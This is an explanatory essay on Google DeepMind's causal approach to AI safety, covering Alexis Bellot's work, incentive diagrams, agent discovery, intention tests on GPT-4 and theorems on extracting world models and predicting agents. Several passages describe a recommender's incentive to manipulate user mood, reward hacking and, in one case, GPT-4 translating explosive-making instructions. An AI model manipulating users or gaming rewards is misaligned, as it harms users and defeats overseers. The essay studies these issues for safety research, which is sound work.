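# Alexis Bellot and Google DeepMind's causal approach to AI safety

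## What is the causal approach to AI safety, and how did Alexis Bellot come to it?

Alexis Bellot is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He applies causal inference, the study of what data can reveal about cause and effect, to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm that nobody intended. In the causal approach to AI safety, researchers diagram the causes and effects that link an AI system to its surroundings. They mark the parts that the system controls and the part that determines its reward, then work out mathematically what the system has reason to do. Most of the basic concepts predate Bellot's involvement, and his contribution concerns prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which he wrote with Richens and Everitt, derives limits on how much an observer can infer about what an agent will do in one environment from what it did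 in another.

Bellot came to the subject through medicine. After a mathematics degree at Imperial College London and a master's in statistics at Oxford, he wrote a Cambridge PhD on machine learning for healthcare under Mihaela van der Schaar. His papers from those years cover problems such as predicting how long patients will survive and which hospital patients risk dangerously low blood sugar. In June 2021 he became a postdoc with Elias Bareinboim at Columbia University, where he worked on the foundations of causal inference, and in May 2022 he joined DeepMind. His papers in ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, move from survival analysis to causal effects and how far conclusions carry over from one environment to another, and then, in 2025, to the behaviour of agents. That July he gave a workshop talk titled *From Causal Models to AI Safety Guarantees*. The bibliography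 lists nothing of his from 2026, but his own page still gave the DeepMind post in January 2026.

His co-author Tom Everitt, also at Google DeepMind, is the central figure of the Causal Incentives Working Group, a loose collection of researchers who use causal models to understand agents and their incentives. Everitt is the contact for anyone who wants to join, and his name is on 18 of the 20 papers the group lists. In an Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls conversations with Everitt in 2019 about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, which seemed relevant to AI safety. The group thanked Bellot in its 2023 essay series, but he seems to have been a collaborator more than a member. A tutorial from that summer, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), includes Jonathan Richens in its roster but not Bellot.

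Google DeepMind now calls this line of work "Causal Alignment". Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say it aims to find the limits of what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They hope it will eventually lead to practical tools.

### Models, interventions and a garden

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved factors. All the randomness comes from the unobserved factors.

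This example uses the rain, sprinkler and lawn from the tutorial by Carey and colleagues, with some invented numbers. Each week is equally likely to be wet or dry. The owner runs the sprinkler in dry weeks and only then. The lawn has a 90% chance of being green in a wet week, 50% in a dry week with the sprinkler on, and 10% in a dry week with it off. These rules can be written as three equations, one each for the weather, the sprinkler and the lawn.

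An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it. Under do(sprinkler = off), the owner's rule no longer applies and the other two equations stay the same, so the lawn is green in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of weeks. Under do(sprinkler = on), it is green in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of weeks, so the sprinkler helps the lawn.

A neighbour who records the sprinkler and the lawn, but not the weather, would be unlikely to guess that the sprinkler helps the grass. The lawn is green in 90% of the weeks with the sprinkler off and in only 50% of the weeks with it on. The records would be exactly the same for a different garden, where a timer switches the sprinkler on at random and something in the water damages the grass.

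| Share of weeks with a green lawn | Owner waters in dry weeks | Timer, harmful water |
|---|---|---|
| Diary, sprinkler on | 50% | 50% |
| Diary, sprinkler off | 90% | 90% |
| do(sprinkler = on) | 70% | 50% |
| do(sprinkler = off) | 50% | 90% |

More weeks of records would not help, because both gardens would produce the same diary. Recording the weather would show which garden it is, but the diary would still not contain the 10% figure, because the owner never leaves the sprinkler off in a dry week. The diary does limit the answer to a range. Green weeks with the sprinkler off make up 45% of all weeks. The sprinkler is on in another 50%, and without it, all of those weeks might have been green, or none. So the answer for do(sprinkler = off) is between 45% and 95%.

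Several of Bellot's 2024 papers derive ranges like this for much harder problems. His April 2025 post *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety*, which makes the case for causality research, opens with the same idea, that records will probably never include the outcome of every possible experiment, so the missing answers have to come from other data plus assumptions.

### What a system has reason to do

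A causal influence diagram is the graph of such a model with some nodes marked as decisions and others as utility, the quantity the agent pursues. A decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into actions. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. Here is a cut-down version, again with invented numbers. The user cares about either football or politics, and a profile tells the recommender which. The recommender picks a topic and a tone, plain or inflammatory. An inflammatory post leaves the user worked up; a plain one does not. The chance of a click is 30%, plus 30 points if the topic matches the user's interest, plus 20 points if the user is worked up. The diagram has these arrows:

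- interest → profile → post
- post → mood → clicks
- post → clicks, and interest → clicks

The best policy is to match the topic and inflame, for an 80% chance of a click.

A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy reacts to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The user's interest has one, because setting it to politics instead of football changes the profile and therefore the post.

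Designers want a system to react to some variables, such as its shutdown button, but not to others, such as race in a university's grade predictor. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, the predictor has an incentive to react to race because race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school helps to predict the grade. Gender has no such effect on grades in that example, so there is no response incentive for gender even when it is one of the predictor's inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to react to race.

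An *instrumental control incentive* exists on a variable when the agent's decision can affect its utility through that variable. The test is to keep the post the recommender chose but give the user the mood that a different post would have produced. The incentive exists if this changes the expected clicks under every optimal policy. In the example, expected clicks on the matched, inflammatory post fall from 80% to 60% when the user has the mood of someone who saw a plain post. The recommender therefore has an incentive to control the user's mood, although no designer asked for that.

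Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone can rule this incentive out. If no path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is such a path, some choices of numbers create it, but not all do. For example, the incentive disappears if the bonus for mood is zero instead of 20 points. The graph also can't distinguish a bonus of 20 points from a bonus of one, and someone has to know where the arrows go to draw it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but say of the second that the arrows often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective.

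They also propose fixing this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the *original* user, instead of for real clicks. Mood is then no longer on any path to the utility, so the control incentive on it disappears, while the incentive to show relevant posts remains. The designers must train the predictor carefully, for example on how many clicks each post would get if shown on its own. Otherwise, its predictions will include the effect of earlier posts on the user.

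Another problem is that a plain matched post and an inflammatory matched post both score 60% under the new reward. The recommender no longer gains by choosing the inflammatory post, but it also has no reason to avoid it. Instrumental control incentives exclude side effects by definition, so the absence of such an incentive does not rule them out.

### Agents and intentions

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which node is the agent's decision. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to replace that judgement with an experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

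Their running example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with probability 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 10% and the mouse learns of the change, the figures swap and the mouse goes left. The mouse is an agent because it changes its policy in this way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is clearly not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

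The experiment can also distinguish ends from means. The mouse reacts to how slippery the ice is only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Without that link, it stops reacting to the ice, which shows that its position was a means to getting the cheese and the cheese was the end.

A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave exactly as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, for most systems that learn by trial and error from a reward, the training process is an agent, but the finished network, which no longer learns, generally is not.

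Kenton and colleagues count this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It is a bit awkward for safety, because people deploy the finished network. Language models are even harder to classify. Their weights are also fixed, but they change what they do when the prompt describes a changed situation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue on this ground, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, that GPT-4 is roughly an adaptive agent.

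The guarantee behind the discovery procedure also rests on strong assumptions, namely that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. These conditions can nearly be met in a software simulation, but with a company or a person they are mostly a thought experiment.

Ward and colleagues wanted to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer have a reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy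 the car, even if he knew that he would.

The recommender is a numerical example of the same kind. Suppose the user will be worked up whatever the recommender shows. A plain matched post then earns 80%, as much as the inflammatory one. The inflammatory post no longer has an advantage, so the recommender intends to work the user up. When an agent has several reasons and no single one would suffice, the full definition fixes a set of outcomes together. It requires this set to be as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

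Intention and instrumental control incentives both require a path in the graph from the decision through the outcome to the utility. But the incentive depends on optimal policies for the task, while intention depends on the policy this agent follows, given what it believes. Philosophers have long discussed a man who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of the car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend that death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

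Nobody can directly read what a neural network believes, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intention, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They tried it on GPT-4 with a prompt from someone with a suspected heart attack, asking whether to chew aspirin. The model told the person to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get an ambulance there, which seems right.

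In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence both guaranteed the outcome and drew attention to what the text was about. Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural test agrees with the belief-based definition when the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. GPT-4's refusal does not appear to meet these conditions, and with language models it is difficult to fix an outcome through the prompt without also giving the model new information.

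### Can the analysis serve as a filter?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI on training AI systems from human feedback, was sceptical of the incentive analysis before either of these definitions appeared. In spring 2021 he took questions on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and a reader asked how valuable he found the causal incentives agenda.

In *AMA*, Christiano thought it was a good idea to analyse deployed systems in this way and to get researchers thinking formally about them. But he expected most of the systems people want to deploy to have problematic control incentives, so the analysis could not work as a filter. Researchers would then need to know in much more detail how a particular agent responds to its incentives, and he was less sure what a general framework would contribute to that. He also doubted that the diagrams covered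 enough. For example, if one system predicts the world and another optimises those predictions, there is an incentive to manipulate the world, and he did not see an easy way to capture it. He warned that all his answers in the thread were half-baked.

Ryan Carey, a lead author on the 2021 paper, wrote the main reply. He immediately gave up the filter, agreeing that removing control incentives on all variables was infeasible. His more modest goal was to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive or why that is impossible under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility would at least be a reason to put resources into other approaches. He also agreed that specific effects, such as a given decision causing a given outcome, matter more for safety than whether one variable influences another. He conceded that the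 group had not engaged much with safety in the past year, partly because the projects had to fit into people's PhDs. Everitt added, on the two-system example, that the group was extending the analysis to several agents and was fairly confident of reaching a good account.

Carey's retreat seems right, because a useful recommender needs a control incentive on clicks or predicted clicks. Without one, it has no reason to show people what they like. The useful question is which other variables it has a control incentive on.

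Later work delivered some of what he promised. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention singles out specific outcomes, as he had wanted. Carey's thesis defines impact incentives, which cover side effects, and proves that a system will not harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. The thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

Christiano's point about particular agents is harder to address with these tools. A causal influence diagram describes a task, and two networks trained on the same task may still respond to it differently. Telling them apart requires finding out what each network has learned about the effects of its own actions.

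## What must a capable agent have learned about its environment?

We can infer some of what an agent has learned by working out what it must know to perform as well as it does. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. A distribution shift is a change in how the environment works between training and deployment. The result holds regardless of how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

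### A doctor and two drugs

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so the doctor needs to know how that treatment affects diseases and symptoms to make good decisions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the idea of the proof with a choice between two treatments. The numbers below are invented.

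Every patient responds to either drug A or drug B, and a gene affects which. Among people with the gene, 80% respond to A. The doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible but has to give the whole ward the same drug, and can't see who has the gene or who will respond to what. An observer who knows this aim tries to work out the 80% figure only from what the doctor prescribes.

The observer sets up a series of unusual wards and tells the doctor how each was set up. In each ward, the observer switches the gene on in a random share *q* of the patients and makes the rest respond only to B. Drug A would then cure 0.8*q* of the ward, and B would cure everyone else. A doctor who knows the 80% figure prescribes B when *q* is small and changes to A once 0.8*q* passes one half, at *q* = 62.5%. The observer sees the change there and calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%.

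A doctor who thought that everyone with the gene responds to A would switch treatments at 50%. In a ward just past that point, A cures 40% of patients and B would have cured 60%, so the doctor's regret is 20 percentage points. If the doctor's regret never exceeds 4 points, the doctor must switch somewhere between 60% and 65%, and the observer's estimate falls between 77% and 83%.

Switching the gene off instead gives the corresponding figure for people without it. If the two figures differ, the gene affects the response, which is the kind of fact you could not learn from the neighbour's garden diary.

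The full proof repeats this trick for every variable that influences the utility, and recovers both the arrows of the causal graph and the probabilities. If the agent is optimal, the recovery is exact except in rare environments where the numbers cancel out. If the agent has a small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these shifts.

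The theorem relies on strong assumptions about the agent. The agent has to do well under interventions on every environment variable, including the ones it can't observe, and under random mixtures of those interventions. It also learns exactly what has changed, as the doctor does. Richens and Everitt defend this last assumption well, arguing that adapting to an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

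A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect any environment variable its utility depends on. This allows for diagnosis but excludes robots and the recommender that changes its user's mood. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they did not prove it. They thank Bellot, among others, for comments.

### From new environments to new goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction by keeping the environment the same and varying the goals of an agent that acts in it step by step. The preprint is by Richens, David Abel, Bellot and Everitt. The proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning list the paper as *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, without Bellot.

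The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These transition probabilities are fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

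A sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by following a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success on every goal with up to *n* sub-goals. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

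To extract a transition probability, an observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. If the mouse on ice, which ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, followed instructions, it could be told to try going right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. With its first move, the mouse bets on how many attempts will succeed, going left for at most *k* or right for more than *k*. It has unlimited time, so it can always get back for another attempt. Its chance of winning either bet depends only on *k* and the 75% success rate.

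| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | more than 7 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | at most 8 |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | at most 9 |

An optimal mouse changes its bet at *k* = 8. The observer subtracts a half from 8, divides by the ten attempts and gets 75%. The estimate is usually less exact. With a failure rate of 20%, the mouse could also take the worse side at *k* = 7, where the chances are close, and the estimate would then be 65%. The observer needs to see only the first move for each value of *k*, not the attempts.

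In both proofs, the observer gradually changes one number, either the make-up of the ward or the value of *k*, until the agent's choice flips.

### How accurate is the extracted model?

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening bet takes one, so ten attempts make a goal of 21 sub-goals. If the true transition probability is *P*, Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate is wrong by at most

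√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| True probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Sub-goals *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 51 | 10 points |
| 50% | 0 | 201 | 5 points |
| 50% | 0.9 | 501 | 10 points |
| 1% | 0 | 51 | 2 points |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have learned an accurate model, if it keeps up that rate on long enough goals. In the last row, however, an error of two percentage points is twice the probability itself, so an agent can be optimal on all goals of that length without having learned that the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. This is a gap for safety, since some of the events that matter most are rare.

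An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of this. It has to know which action makes the desired next state most likely, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about any single transition probability from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. Its actions would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

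For longer goals, they conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Model-free agents learn which actions work without building an explicit model of the environment. Part of their appeal was that they seemed to avoid the difficulty of learning such a model.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with 10 agents for each amount of experience, and then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices.

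All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the error bound gave no guarantee, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. The error also fell at the rate in the theorem, in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth that the agents could handle with an average regret of 4%.

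Asking about longer goals helped only up to a point. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. For the least experienced agents, it barely changed. This is probably because the procedure can't recover more than the agents had learned.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since explained part of this success by proving that low *average* regret on the observer's questions is enough, even for agents that choose at random. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the error that Nayebi's bound allows never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are.

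The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each agent learned an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure used only the agent's choices, but the agent certainly had a model to find. A test on a model-free agent would have been more informative.

### Why new goals take less causal knowledge

Suppose pressing a button makes a warning light and a siren come on together 90% of the time, and otherwise neither comes on. An agent that knows this can plan for any goal involving the light and the siren without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone disconnects the siren, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the light will still come on.

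Richens and colleagues make this argument in general form for two variables that change in the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, but these are usually consistent with either variable causing the other. Handling new environments, as in the 2024 theorem, therefore requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

Nayebi also points out that even exact transition probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If two actions each work half the time, the second might always work when the first fails, or it might always fail too, and the probabilities are the same in both cases. Some definitions of harm compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so an overseer would need more than the extracted model to apply them.

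### Can overseers use the model?

Richens and colleagues think that extracting models from agents can help with safety. Many safety proposals need an accurate predictive model, for example to check an agent's plans before it carries them out, but black-box agents may become capable in environments that nobody knows how to model. The theorem guarantees that overseers can extract a model from any sufficiently capable agent, and the guaranteed accuracy rises as the agent gets better at long tasks. Long tasks are also where Richens and colleagues expect more trouble from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not want.

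They concede that they have proved only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table, even though the table itself makes no predictions.

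The extracted model also describes the environment, not the agent's goal, which the observer already knows in both theorems. Levine notes that an observer can't infer both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

In practice, the observer has to start with a list of the environment's states, and drawing up that list may be the hard part in a domain that people do not understand. The observer also needs to know that the agent is competent on these particular goals. Near the point where the mouse changes its bet, even the best choice wins only about half the time, so telling a well-informed mouse from one that guesses would take a great many trials. Anyone able to run those trials could instead count how often the mouse slips. The guarantee is therefore most useful if there is some other reason to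 trust the agent's competence on the observer's questions.

### When the agent can't see everything

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which real agents rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to choose at random. For a randomising agent, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also found that simpler questions, such as whether one success is more likely than a run of failures, are enough for agents that do not randomise.

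The extension holds even for an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent needs its knowledge only for the opening bet, because it has unlimited time and, if it wanders at random, will keep returning to the right square and making more attempts.

Cifuentes admits that the result is odd and traces it to how the goals are worded. They refer to the true states, which the agent can't see, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing would not need to learn anything about the transitions. The theorem might also be false if there were a penalty for taking too long. Most useful tasks have a deadline, so this version of the theorem probably has little bearing on agents in practice.

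Nayebi's version is closer to a real agent's situation because the bets are about future observations, but it establishes less. Environments with different hidden workings can produce identical observations, so low regret does not generally reveal the true transition probabilities. An observer can instead recover how likely a given observation is after a given series of actions. The observer offers the agent a choice between a bet on that observation and a lottery with known odds, then raises the lottery's odds until the agent prefers it.

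Nayebi also proved that some agents need memory. Suppose two different histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence. An agent with low regret on such pairs has to remember which history it went through. The proof doesn't show that the agent has anything like a map of its surroundings.

### True models and believed models

Economists and philosophers have long inferred beliefs from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. In *Subjective Causality* (2024), Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont proved a similar result for beliefs about cause and effect, using preferences between interventions.

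Richens and colleagues point out that beliefs recovered in this way need not be true. It may even be possible to assign beliefs and a utility to an agent that has learned nothing and acts completely at random. Their own theorem assumes the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the model it yields has to be roughly correct. It also does not need Savage's assumption that the agent ranks all possible actions consistently, which most current AI systems would not do.

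The theorem does not apply to an agent that acts competently given its beliefs but is mistaken about the world. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant for this case, which assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

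## Can an agent's behaviour in a new setting be predicted from its past behaviour?

An agent's behaviour in a new setting can be predicted only in part from its past behaviour. In 2025, Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a particular decision in the new setting. They assume that the agent knows what its decisions do in the setting where it was observed, and that in the new one it will choose whatever it believes is best. Even with these assumptions, the observer often can't rule out any decision.

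The beliefs here are a way of describing behaviour. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. Bellot and colleagues treat an AI system's world model the same way, without claiming that the system contains anything like one. The theorems about capable agents give some reason to expect the description to fit such agents.

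### From unknown effects to unknown beliefs

The method comes from Bellot's earlier work in statistics, much of it on partial identification, which means deriving a range for a quantity when the data cannot determine its exact value. The 45% to 95% range for the lawn with the sprinkler forced off is an example. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023), which Bellot wrote alone, deals with ranges for causal effects when the data only partly determine the causal graph.

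Bellot has also worked on applying findings from one environment to another. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists a 2023 paper of his among the methods that use data from related environments to narrow down an action's possible rewards before a learner tries it.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ask how badly a predictor could do in an environment it has no data from. In one constructed example, a classifier is wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the two environments with data, but 49% of the time in the new one, because it relies on a variable whose mechanism changes. A classifier that uses only the direct causes of the outcome is wrong 20% of the time in every environment, while one that uses only a consequence of the outcome is wrong at most 5% of the time. Low error in the old environments is therefore a poor guide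 to error in the new one, and using only direct causes is not a reliable way to choose a classifier either. Their method takes a list of the mechanisms that may differ between environments, then searches for the largest error possible under any causal model consistent with that list and the data.

The unknown in these papers is how the world works, but in the 2025 paper it is how the agent thinks the world works. Even an observer who knows the true environment can't be sure what the agent will do, because the agent may be wrong about situations it has never encountered.

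### The same records, opposite choices

Bellot's central assumption, called grounding, is that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects in the environment where it was observed. This is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error.

The preference gap between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility under the agent's world model. An agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions in the new setting. Ruling out a decision requires an alternative whose preference gap over it is positive in every world model that fits the records. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one decision. When there are only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

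In the paper's main example, a medical AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Recovery has a utility of 1 and any other outcome has 0. Blood pressure, *Z*, affects recovery and is at either level 0 or level 1, with 40% of patients at level 1. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The observer wants to know which treatment the system will choose.

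The table gives two world models the system might have. Each row represents a fifth of the patients, and each cell shows whether they recover with treatment 0 and with treatment 1.

| Usual level of *Z* | At usual level (both models) | Model A, *Z* fixed at 1 | Model B, *Z* fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
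| 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| **Recovery rate** | **0.4 / 0.6** | **0.2 / 0.8** | **0.8 / 0.4** |

These groups are hidden from the observer, who sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. Those frequencies are the same in both models. But when everyone's blood pressure is fixed at level 1, a system with model A prefers treatment 1, and a system with model B prefers treatment 0.

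More records of the same kind would not help, because three fifths of the patients are normally at level 0 and no record shows how they would respond at level 1. With treatment 1, the system could expect a recovery rate anywhere from 40%, if none of those three fifths recover, to 100%, if they all do. With treatment 0, the range is 20% to 80%. The preference gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

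### When can an observer rule a decision out?

Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a test. In the simplest case, the agent has no information about the individual patient and utility is either 0 or 1. The observer can then rule out a decision *d′* exactly when, for some other decision *d*,

P(*z* and *Y* = 1 under *d*) + P(*z* and *Y* = 0 under *d′*) > 1.

Here *z* is the value that the intervention fixes, *Y* is the utility, and both probabilities come from the old setting. The first probability is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from *d*, since everyone who did not have *z* might fail. One minus the second probability is the highest success rate it could expect from *d′*. The test is therefore met when the worst case for *d* is better than the best case for *d′*.

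For the medical system, the sums are only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Suppose instead that 90% of patients were at level 1, that 80% of all patients given treatment 1 were at level 1 and recovered, and that 60% of all patients given treatment 0 were at level 1 and did not recover. The sum is now 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The system must expect at least 80% of patients to recover with treatment 1 and at most 40% with treatment 0, so it will choose treatment 1.

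Neither probability can exceed the share of cases in which *z* occurred. If *z* occurred less than half the time under both decisions, the sum stays below 1 and the test always fails. With only 40% of patients at level 1, no pattern of recoveries could have made the medical system predictable. This is a severe restriction for safety, because many of the settings people worry about are rare in training. If an agent was unsupervised in 1% of its training episodes, the sum for an unsupervised setting is at most 0.02.

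Experiments can help predict the agent's behaviour. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet, and that each is independently at the required level in 60% of patients. Both are at that level in only 36%, so the ordinary records are useless. But if the agent has also worked in a trial that fixed blood pressure, and is grounded there too, only diet still varies, and it is at the required level in 60% of cases. The sum can now reach 1.2. Bellot and colleagues proved that combining environments in this way never makes the bounds worse.

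Oddly, the test uses only the outcomes of each decision, not the agent's own choices. An observer can calculate these outcomes from any policy that sometimes tries every decision in every situation. If the agent is grounded, its choices in the old setting add no information, because the outcomes already determine which decision it thought best there. Two agents grounded in the same environment therefore get the same bounds, even if one has model A and the other has model B. Christiano wanted to know how a particular agent responds to its incentives, but this theorem can't be used to distinguish one grounded agent from another.

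### Changes of an unknown kind

So far, the agent has known exactly what changed, but often it will know only that something about a variable is different, as when a hospital system moves to a new region. Bellot and colleagues proved that in that case an observer can't rule out any decision by the agent, whatever the records contain.

To see why, suppose the medical system learns only that blood pressure now works differently. It might conclude that every patient has switched to the other level. No record covers any patient at their other level, so the system could believe that treatment 1 now always works and treatment 0 never does, or the reverse, and the preference gap can therefore be anything from −1 to 1. The formal proof builds such models by sorting patients into a finite number of types according to how they would respond at each level, a technique from Bellot's work with Jalaldoust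 and Bareinboim.

Some information about the new setting can narrow the range again. In another version of the example, the system moves to older patients and learns that 90% of them are at level 1, but not why. For patients at level 1, the lower bounds on the two preference gaps are about −0.55 and −1. The second is the lowest possible value, so it rules nothing out. These bounds are also cruder than those in Theorem 1, and an agent may be predictable even when they do not show it.

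### Does the agent think its decisions are fair or harmful?

An overseer may also want to know whether an agent believes it is treating people fairly. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, in which a decision is fair if the person would have got the same utility from it had they belonged to another group. The perceived fairness gap is the difference between the two utilities, according to the agent's world model.

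Grounding fixes an agent's beliefs about its decisions, but not about what would happen if someone's group were different. Suppose a lending system correctly believes that approved applicants from one group get an average utility of 0.7. It could believe that the same people would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the change in average utility it expects from switching their group could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This interval always has a width of 1 and contains 0, so behaviour alone can never show that the agent thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is close to fair.

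They also consider direct discrimination, which is the effect of group membership when the agent's other inputs are held fixed. They point out that behaviour constrains this measure, but only weakly. By their formula, the width of the interval is 2 minus the share of people who have those inputs, so it is never less than 1. This interval, too, always contains 0.

Harm is defined by comparison with a default decision. For a yes-or-no outcome, the perceived harm of a decision is the probability, in the agent's world model, that the decision fails and the default would have succeeded. The range printed in Theorem 6 does not fit this definition. It runs from max(0, E_d + E_d0 − 1) to min(E_d, E_d0), where E_d is the success rate of the decision and E_d0 is that of the default. If both always succeed, the perceived harm is 0, but the printed minimum is 1.

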